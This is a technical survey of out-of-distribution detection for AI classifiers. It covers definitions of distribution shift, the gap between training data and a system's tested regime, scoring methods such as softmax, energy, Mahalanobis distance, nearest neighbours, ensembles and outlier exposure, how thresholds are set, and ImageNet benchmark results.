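# Out-of-distribution detection: flagging inputs beyond an AI system's tested regime

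## What does it mean for an input to lie outside what an AI system was tested on?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an AI system has received an input unlike the data used to develop it, early enough for the system to withhold its usual output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of an image classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier outputs two probabilities that must add up to one, so it cannot answer "neither". If some feature of the aeroplane happens to fall on the dog side of the boundary, the classifier will answer "dog", perhaps with great confidence. To withhold that answer, the system would need to recognise that neither label applies.

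The same problem arises where a wrong answer does more harm. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a skin-lesion classifier given an image of a condition it was not trained on, or of skin with no lesion. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a self-driving car as the standard example, since it should alert the driver and hand over control when the scene is unfamiliar.

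Engineers had worked on machines that decline to answer long before neural networks became good at images. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow showed that a character-recognition machine should reject a character instead of naming it when the probability of its best guess falls below a limit, which depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a rejection. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct and that every input is one of the known characters, and the aeroplane breaks both conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented the wider problem as a topic for safety research. It called for systems that either perform well in new conditions or recognise that they are performing badly, so that they can ask a person or act conservatively. Its example is a cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and then brings harsh chemicals into an office, or tries to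 wash the office pet with soap. Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced a way to measure detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They mixed a classifier's own test data with data from elsewhere and checked whether its confidence was lower on the data from elsewhere. It usually was, but the confidence figures were still badly misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

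### Distributions and shifts

A distribution describes how often each possible pair of an input and its correct answer comes from a given source. Photographs that owners upload to a pet-adoption site, for example, come from a different source than frames from an airport security camera. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

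Researchers disagree about how different the source has to be. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count any difference between the training distribution *P*ᵗʳ(*X*, *Y*) and the test distribution *P*ᵗᵉ(*X*, *Y*), where *X* is the input and *Y* the right answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, observed that even the founding papers had left the term undefined. They proposed a much stricter definition, under which a source is OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has practically none. If the pet site begins to receive more cats than before, its distribution has shifted under the first definition but is not OOD under the second.

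Neither definition settles whether a single photograph is out of distribution. A detector can only estimate how unlikely such a photograph would be if it came from the reference source, and that source does produce some unlikely photographs. A hairless cat, for example, is rare on the pet site but still belongs there. Li and colleagues separate OOD detection from anomaly detection because an anomaly may just be a rare item from the usual source.

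Inputs can shift in two ways that call for opposite responses. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers follow the same rule, so *P*(*X*) changes while *P*(*Y*|*X*) does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a classifier whose training images showed dogs only on grass. A good classifier would still answer "dog". In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a kind for which the system has no right answer, like the aeroplane, and the best it can do is refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a blurred dog as in-distribution, whereas Tamang and colleagues call any covariate shift OOD. The wider definition suits a deployed system better, since fog can also make a classifier give wrong answers.

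A third possibility is that the rule connecting inputs to answers changes while the inputs stay the same, which no detector that looks only at inputs can catch. Tamang and colleagues mention models that forecast electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity, and that fail as renewable energy spreads. The correct forecast for a 20-degree evening has changed, although the inputs look the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already warned that the assumption behind covariate shift, a constant *P*(*Y*|*X*), cannot be tested when new inputs arrive without their correct answers.

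Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the reference data. For a cat-or-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD. Benchmarks define these categories differently. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) called a dataset near if only its classes differed from the reference data, and far if the style of picture plainly differed as well. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues found the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, too varied to sort by meaning. They instead labelled OOD datasets near if existing detectors performed poorly on them. On ImageNet, the common finding that near OOD is harder to detect is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were labelled.

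### Pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation

All these definitions depend on "the reference data", but in a modern AI system that term could refer to more than one thing. A large language model learns first from an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then from smaller sets of instructions and preferred answers (fine-tuning). Before release, its developers test it on a limited collection of tasks and situations, and the range this evaluation covers is the system's tested regime.

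Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage of training. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. The pretraining data contained plenty of code, so the request is familiar at that stage, but the fine-tuning data contained nothing in that format. If the model fails, it is because it couldn't follow the instruction rather than because it lacked programming knowledge, and the two problems need different fixes. They add that outsiders often cannot inspect the pretraining data, so they cannot compare a new input with it.

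Researchers who want to be sure that an input is new to a model therefore have to build the case themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, because such stories contain practically no spelling mistakes. The researchers then misspelled a chosen share of the words, so they knew the input was new to the model.

For some systems, the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) no longer depends on the pretraining data. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, can sort photographs into whatever classes a user types in. Miyai and colleagues explain that "OOD" here means outside the user's list of classes. If the user types "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an aeroplane is OOD, even though CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included many aeroplanes.

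The stages that Wang and colleagues distinguish do not include evaluation, but an input can resemble the training data without having been covered by evaluation. Suppose that the developers of an assistant for pharmacists check its answers on adult doses only, and a nurse then asks about a dose for a newborn. The pretraining text surely included paediatric handbooks, and the wording of the question resembles thousands of others from fine-tuning. A detector that compares the question with either body of data would not flag it, even though nobody has checked whether the assistant gets newborn doses right. Conversely, testers sometimes write bizarre prompts that resemble nothing in the training data, and the system's behaviour on those prompts is then known.

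An input can lie outside the tested regime even when its wording is identical to that of a tested input. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists users, tools, feedback and permissions among the things that may differ between evaluation and deployment. If developers tested an email assistant with read-only access, it is in an untested situation once it can send messages, even if it receives the same requests as before. Good test results can hide this problem. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a language model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals, the form of interaction or a hidden assumption changes.

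A novelty detector is any procedure that flags unfamiliar inputs. It measures unfamiliarity against the data its builders fitted it to, which is usually training data. A flag then means that the input is unlike the training data, and an unflagged input may still be untested. To detect untested inputs, a detector would need to compare them with a record of what the evaluation covered, including tools and permissions.

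### Score, threshold and response

Any detection scheme has three parts. A score expresses how unfamiliar an input is. A threshold turns the score into a decision. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the detector flags input *x* when *S*(*x*) ≥ λ, where *S* is the score and λ the threshold. The response is what the system does with a flagged input, for example deferring to a person. Methods of scoring vary widely, but the arithmetic for judging them is the same for all. Here are ten photographs with invented scores, for a cat-or-dog classifier and a threshold of 0.5:

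| Photograph | Source | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | in-distribution | 0.05 | accepted |
| Labrador | in-distribution | 0.10 | accepted |
| Black cat | in-distribution | 0.15 | accepted |
| Terrier | in-distribution | 0.20 | accepted |
| Poodle | in-distribution | 0.30 | accepted |
| Fox | OOD | 0.35 | accepted (miss) |
| Rabbit | OOD | 0.55 | flagged |
| Car | OOD | 0.70 | flagged |
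| Hairless cat | in-distribution | 0.80 | flagged (false alarm) |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.90 | flagged |

The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, here one of six, or 17%. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag, one of four, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, three of four. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on how common OOD inputs are.

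Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it above 0.80 stops the detector from flagging the hairless cat but makes it miss the rabbit and the car. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. The ten photographs give 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The aeroplane outscores all six cats and dogs, while the car, the rabbit and the fox each outscore all but the hairless cat. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so a detector can do well even if its scores are absurd. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about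 random noise still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident about digits.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, however, and one with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at the threshold chosen. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They applied it to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset, 11% from another and 51% from a third, which consisted of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90. An operator can fix the false alarm rate in advance because it depends only on familiar inputs, which are usually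 plentiful, but the miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the system receives.

### The two meanings of FPR@95

Many papers report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but they differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

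Both papers start from the confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel on CIFAR-10, and they report almost the same number for it. Liang and colleagues give a miss rate of 34.7% in one comparison, and the later paper gives an average false alarm rate of 34.9%. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two rates measure different errors. On the ten photographs, the two rates differ widely. With so few inputs, 95% rounds up to all of them. Accepting all six cats and dogs means missing three of the four OOD inputs, a miss rate of 75%, while catching all four OOD inputs means flagging one of the six cats and dogs, a false alarm rate of 17%.

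The convention even changed between versions of a single benchmark. Yang and colleagues treated familiar inputs as positive, and a year later Zhang and colleagues treated OOD inputs as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without explanation. Both are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the share of OOD inputs missed, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports the share of normal inputs flagged. The AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. A mix-up in FPR@95 is easy to overlook because lower is better under both conventions, so from here on this report states which share each FPR@95 figure measures.

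## How does a novelty detector decide that an input is unfamiliar?

The scores of the ten photographs were invented, but a real detector has to compute them from the input. Most detectors use the classifier they protect. A neural classifier works in stages. It first turns an input *x* into a long list of numbers that describe it, called features (*h*). Its last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit *f*ᵢ, which is high if the features support class *i*. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

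*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

A detector can use the classifier's probabilities, logits or features, or it can ignore the classifier and model the inputs directly. The choice determines how much access to the system the operator needs and what the score measures. No score measures exactly whether the input comes from a different source. Many papers score confidence, so a high value means the input is familiar. The formulas below have the opposite sign where necessary, so that a high value always means the input is unfamiliar.

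### Scores from the classifier's output

The confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured is the largest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability. As an unfamiliarity score it takes the opposite sign:

*S*(*x*) = −maxᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*)

The idea is that a classifier will spread its probability over several classes if the input belongs to none of them. The operator needs only the probabilities and some familiar inputs for setting the threshold. Related scores use all the probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) lists several, including the entropy, −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, and the guessing entropy, which is the average number of guesses needed to name the right class when guessing from the most probable class to the least. If two classes each have a probability of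 one half, the guessing entropy is 1.5.

The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits, which could be useful. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier gives one photograph logits of 8 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and gives another 2 and −5. The gap is 7 in both cases, so the top probability is about 0.999 for both photographs. But the features of the first photograph strongly support "cat", while those of the second support it only weakly and count heavily against "dog".

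Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. They call it the energy, a term from physics:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*))

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the two photographs have energies of about −8 and −2. The second is therefore much less familiar by energy, although the classifier gives both the same top probability. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the top logit. For these photographs that is −8 + 8 and −2 + 2, apart from a remainder of 0.001, so the difference of 6 in energy cancels out. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

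Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs should have low energy because training raises the logit of the right class on each training example, which tends to lower the energy. This is only a tendency, because the training loss depends solely on the class probabilities. Two classifiers with identical probabilities can have quite different energies, so the loss never rewards low energy itself. The same objection applies to their reading of energy as a measure of how probable the input is.

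A simpler way to keep the level of the logits is to use the top logit alone, *S*(*x*) = −maxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*). *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommended it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Suppose a classifier for huskies, malamutes and teapots gives a photograph of a husky the logits (8, 8, 1). The top probability is just under 0.5, which suggests an unfamiliar input, although the photograph is of a familiar kind and only the breed is in doubt. The top logit is still 8. The energy is about −8.7, slightly lower than with one matching breed, because it includes the support for both. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that may assign several labels to one picture, where the probabilities do not have to add up to one.

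ODIN, which missed half of the house numbers in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, modifies the softmax probability in two ways. *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, describes both. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters the input slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, because familiar inputs tend to gain more from such a change. The operator must choose the temperature and the size of the change using some OOD examples, which the other output-based scores do not require. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the temperature cannot restore it, so logits of (8, 1) and (2, −5) give the same top probability as each other at any temperature.

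According to Li and colleagues, all output-based scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known label to assign. An ambiguous photograph from the usual source can therefore look unfamiliar, and an aeroplane with doglike features can look familiar.

### Scores from the classifier's features

The last layer reduces hundreds or thousands of features to one logit per class, which may lose signs that an input is unfamiliar. Feature-based detectors therefore compare a new input's features directly with those of the training data.

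Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance from the new input to the nearest class. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features normally vary. Their score is its square:

*S*(*x*) = minᵢ (*h* − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ᵢ)

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average of the features over the training examples of class *i*. The covariance matrix *C* records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a single class with two unrelated features, an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the formula becomes *h*₁²/4 + *h*₂²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the first scores 1 and the second 16, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature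 and four for the second.

The score makes most sense if each class forms a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all the clouds have the same shape, because it then ranks inputs exactly as their probability density under the nearest class would. Lee and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that such clouds lead to class probabilities of the softmax form. Other distributions lead to the same form, so softmax probabilities do not show that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that they "might" be. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a statistical test to the features of each class and rejected the assumption.

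Lee and colleagues' original method combined scores from several layers of the network and nudged the input much as ODIN does, but most researchers now use only the features just before the logits. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in some image models the magnitude of the feature list varies far more than it would if the features formed Gaussian clouds, and that it affects the score whether or not the input is familiar. They therefore divide each list by its magnitude before fitting the clouds. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the proportions between features affect the score. Müller and Hein also describe the relative Mahalanobis score, which fits one further cloud to all the training data together and subtracts the distance to it. The subtraction is meant to cancel oddities unrelated to the classes, and its inventors intended it for near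 OOD inputs.

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues does without any assumption about shape. It also divides each list of features by its length, and then measures the distance from the new input to the *k*-th closest training example:

*S*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

where *z* stands for the features after the division and *z*₍ₖ₎ for those of the *k*-th neighbour. With *k* greater than 1, a single freak example in the training data cannot make everything near it look familiar. Sun and colleagues set *k* to 50 for CIFAR-10. The difference from the Mahalanobis score shows if a class consists of separate clumps. Suppose photographs of dogs form one clump for heads and another for whole bodies. The average lies in the empty space between them, so an input that falls there has a low Mahalanobis score, but its neighbours are all far away.

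A nearest-neighbor detector needs much more storage than the Mahalanobis score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, each of the 50,000 training images has 512 features, so the detector has to keep about 26 million numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs ten class averages and one covariance matrix, or about 136,000 numbers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the Mahalanobis distance as a way to avoid keeping every training example, though its version uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. Search time is less of a problem. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. They also note that inverting a covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis score requires, can be numerically unstable.

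Some detectors combine features and outputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe NNGuide, which multiplies an output-based confidence score by a measure of how closely the input's features match those of its nearest, confidently classified neighbours. Another detector compares the direction of the features with the weights the last layer uses for each class. It needs access to the network but not to its training data, so it suits a model someone else trained.

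Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The network learned its features to tell the known classes apart, so it may not have any that distinguish a new kind of input from those classes.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A single classifier can give the same output, 50% cat and 50% dog, whether the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell or the classifier had no training examples from which to learn the answer. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data, and the second epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it. An ensemble, a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task, can help to separate the two because its members all fit the training data but may disagree on inputs unlike it.

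Li and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which *H* is entropy and the averages run over the members:

*H*(average *p*) = average *H*(*p*) + *I*

The left side is the total uncertainty of the ensemble's pooled answer. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty of the individual members' answers. The remainder *I*, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and serves as the unfamiliarity score.

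If both members of a two-member ensemble output (0.5, 0.5), the pooled output is also (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. Each member's entropy is also 0.69, so *I*, the epistemic part, is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the pooled output is still (0.5, 0.5), but each member's entropy is only 0.06. The epistemic part is then 0.64, and the detector flags the input.

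The method requires control over training, or at least several trained models, and an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as one classifier. Some versions use less computation by varying only the last layer. RBC Borealis describes a related approach in which a "student" network learns to imitate the internal activity of a "teacher" on familiar inputs. The discrepancy between the two serves as the score, and a large one signals an unfamiliar input because the student was not trained to imitate the teacher on such inputs.

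Disagreement among an ensemble's members shows how uncertain the label remains given the training data. Li and colleagues point out that the members converge on one answer as the training data grow, even for kinds of input absent from those data. Low disagreement therefore does not imply that an input is familiar.

### Density models and reconstruction

A detector can also learn what familiar inputs look like without using labels or classes. A density model is a generative model that assigns each input a probability density *p*(*x*), and the natural score is *S*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*). For text, the corresponding score is perplexity. The Mahalanobis score is also density-based in a sense, because it amounts to a simple density model of the features.

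Low density is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues note that the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*), and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers that follow a bell curve around 0, and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers 2 and −2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the OOD curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. A detector that uses only the familiar curve must treat them alike. Density also depends on how one records the data. Measuring pixel brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, can change which of two pictures has the higher density.

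A further complication is that inputs with the highest density may hardly ever occur. RBC Borealis illustrates this with a bell curve in 500 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies more than 20 standard deviations away from it, because there is so much more space further out. A picture in which every pixel had its average value would be in the same position: highly probable by its density, and unlike any real photograph. Typicality tests address this by flagging an input whose log density is far from the usual value in either direction:

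*S*(*x*) = |log *p*(*x*) − average log *p*|

One extension records several statistics of each input, including its log density, and flags those whose combination of values is rare.

Density models for images also tend to assign higher density to simple pictures, whether or not they are familiar. One remedy estimates a picture's complexity from the size of its compressed file and corrects the density accordingly. Another trains a second density model on training data scrambled so that only the background statistics remain. The score is then the ratio of the two densities, which cancels out the effect of the background.

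A detector can avoid densities by using reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, the score is the error, *S*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². An autoencoder trained on familiar inputs is expected to rebuild others badly. Suppose all familiar points have two equal coordinates, like (3, 3), and the autoencoder stores only the average of a point's coordinates. It rebuilds (3, 3) perfectly but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 2. However, it also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, even if that point is far from all the training data. Reconstruction error therefore measures whether an input follows the same regularities as the training data, and a novel input may well follow them.

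Both approaches need a collection of familiar inputs and a second model that runs alongside the system they protect, but they don't need labels or access to that system.

### Training with example outliers

All the scores so far rely on familiar data alone, apart from ODIN's settings. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed showing the classifier some outliers during training. The operator cannot know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive, so the outliers come from some other large collection, and the hope is that what the classifier learns from them will carry over. Li and colleagues write the training loss as

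*L* = average over familiar (*x*, *y*) of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α × average over outliers *x*′ of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and *u* is the uniform answer that gives every class the same probability. The first term is ordinary training. The second penalises confidence on outliers, and α sets its weight. With two classes, an outlier that receives (0.5, 0.5) adds a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible, whereas one that receives (0.999, 0.001) adds 3.45. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

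The same method can be applied to energy. Liu and colleagues add a training penalty when a familiar example's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below a second, higher limit. This creates a gap in energy between the two groups, which ordinary training does not guarantee. They took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing every picture that also appears in the familiar data.

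Training on outliers can also make a network's features more informative. RBC Borealis gives the example of a classifier that could tell jungle, desert and snow apart by registering only whether a picture is mostly green, yellow or white. Its features would not distinguish a white house from snow, so no score based on them could flag the house as unfamiliar. Training on a wider range of pictures forces the network to represent more than average colour.

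A more direct use of outliers is to give the cat-or-dog classifier a third class, "none of the above", and use that class's probability as the score. But the inputs that belong in this class have no common appearance. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. The extra class picks out inputs that resemble the chosen outliers more than the known classes, which may be enough if the operator knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

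Some methods provide a rejection option without using outliers. OpenMax, which RBC Borealis also describes, adds the extra class to a classifier that has already been trained. It measures how far the logits are from their usual pattern for each likely class and transfers some of the support for those classes to "unknown". Another method replaces the softmax function with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the classifier can answer "no" to all of them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include a third, Deep Gamblers, in which the classifier bets a stake of 1, divided among the classes and an option to abstain. It receives a multiple of what it put on the right class, gets back what it put on abstaining, and loses the rest. With ten classes and a multiple of three, spreading the stake evenly over the classes returns 0.3 and abstaining returns 1, so abstaining is the better bet when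 the classifier is unsure. But it learns to abstain from familiar examples that are hard to classify, so an aeroplane that looked easy to classify would give it no reason to abstain, even if it had never seen one.

### Setting the threshold

With any scoring method, the operator usually chooses a false alarm rate and finds the threshold that produces it on familiar data. For a nearest-neighbour detector, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the *n* familiar scores in ascending order and sets the threshold at the score in position *n*(1 − α), where α is now the chosen false alarm rate. With 1,000 scores and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score, and 50 familiar inputs score above it.

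That paper takes the scores from the reference data. It is safer to take them from held-out data, which come from the same source but were not used to fit the system or the detector. A network has adapted to its training examples, so they tend to look more familiar than new inputs of the same kind. In a nearest-neighbour detector, a training example even counts as its own closest neighbour unless the operator excludes it. A threshold based on the scores of training examples would be too low and would cause more false alarms than intended.

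A strict limit on false alarms requires far more held-out familiar inputs than a loose one. If 1,000 held-out inputs are used to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate on further inputs from the same source will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.5% because of chance in the sample. For a target of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 scores lies above the threshold, and the actual rate could easily be twice the target.

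### One input or a whole batch

The detectors described so far judge each input by itself. An operator can instead test whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as the training data. RBC Borealis describes a typicality test that compares the average log density of a batch with the average for the training data, and notes that it works less well on single examples.

Averaging scores over a batch makes a small shift easier to detect because it removes much of the random variation between inputs. Suppose scores for familiar inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a change of camera raises the average to 0.5. A single-input test with a 5% false alarm rate has a threshold of 1.64 and flags only 13% of pictures from the new camera. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold for a batch of 100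 is 0.164 at the same false alarm rate. A batch from the new camera will exceed that threshold more than 99.9% of the time.

But a batch test cannot replace a single-input test. If 99 of the 100 pictures are familiar and one is an aeroplane with a score of 5, the aeroplane raises the batch average by only 0.05, which is well below the threshold. The single-input test flags it easily. A batch test also has to wait for the whole batch, and it does not identify which inputs are responsible. It can raise a false alarm if the inputs are not independent, such as when a camera sends 100 frames of the same hairless cat. Since a system that runs for months tests many batches, false alarms also accumulate.

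A batch test suits an operator who wants to know whether the source has changed and the system needs new tests or training. To withhold one particular answer, the system needs a score for that input. The families of scores compare as follows:

| Family | Signal | Access needed | Cost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Top class probability | Probabilities | Almost none | Is the classifier unsure which known class fits? |
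| Maximum logit, energy | Level of the logits | Logits | Almost none | Is the support for the known classes weak? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for normal variation | Features and labelled training data | One pass over the training data, little storage | Are the features far from every known class? |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the *k*-th closest training example | Features and training data | Storage of all training features, a search for each input | Are there few training examples with similar features? |
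| Ensemble | Disagreement between members | Several trained models | Training and running every member | Do the training data leave the label open? |
| Density model | Low or atypical density | Familiar inputs, no labels | Training and running a second model | Is such an input rare in the familiar source? |
| Reconstruction | Error of the rebuilt input | Familiar inputs, no labels | Training and running a second model | Does the input break the regularities of familiar data? |
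| Outlier exposure | Top probability or energy after extra training | Control of training, example outliers | Retraining or fine-tuning | Does the classifier treat the input as it learned to treat the outliers? |
| Added "other" class | Probability of the extra class | Control of training, example outliers | Retraining | Does the input resemble the outliers more than the known classes? |

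## How reliably are unfamiliar images detected, and why do detectors fail?

Most tests of novelty detectors use images, and the largest use ImageNet's thousand classes as the familiar kinds. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier that labels 91.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the best detector for each of 15 collections of OOD photographs missed between 1.2% and 65% of the photographs, depending on the collection. These miss rates are lower than an operator should expect, because the operator could not identify the best detector in advance.

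The table shows nine of the collections. Its last column comes mainly from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which examined 400 photographs from each of the older collections and found that many contained one of ImageNet's classes after all.

| Collection | Content | Miss rate | AUROC | Photographs with a familiar class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 1.2% | 0.998 | 2.5% |
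| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 5.8% | 0.988 | 4.9% |
| NINCO | 64 varied classes | 16.9% | 0.967 | Removed by hand |
| ImageNet-OOD | 637 varied classes | 18.8% | 0.962 | Removed by hand |
| Textures | Patterns such as stripes | 21.2% | 0.941 | 25.6% |
| Places | Scenes such as cornfields | 25.3% | 0.946 | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close to ImageNet's | 33.1% | 0.927 | 41.6% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 40.2% | 0.884 | 57.0% |
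| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 65.0% | 0.842 | Removed by hand |

The hardest collection consists of 655 mislabeled photographs from ImageNet itself. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept a photograph only if their annotators agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet's thousand classes. These photographs were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot pick them out by a difference in style, as it might with pictures from another source. But the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for a familiar class, so the 65% is an estimate for lookalikes, not for unfamiliar photographs in general.

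The OpenOOD benchmark shows a similar gap between near and far OOD. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on it. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ResNet-50, an older standard network, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on near OOD and 0.85 on far OOD. ASH, which trims the features before computing an energy score, had 0.78 and 0.96. The CLIP-based detector of *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached 0.84 on NINCO, a near set, and 0.97 on Textures, a far one. Some gap is inevitable here because the benchmark sorts ImageNet's near and far sets by difficulty. It sorts CIFAR-10's by content, and the gap remains. The CLIP-based detector scored 0.92 on CIFAR-100, which also consists of small photographs of objects, and 1.00 on handwritten digits.

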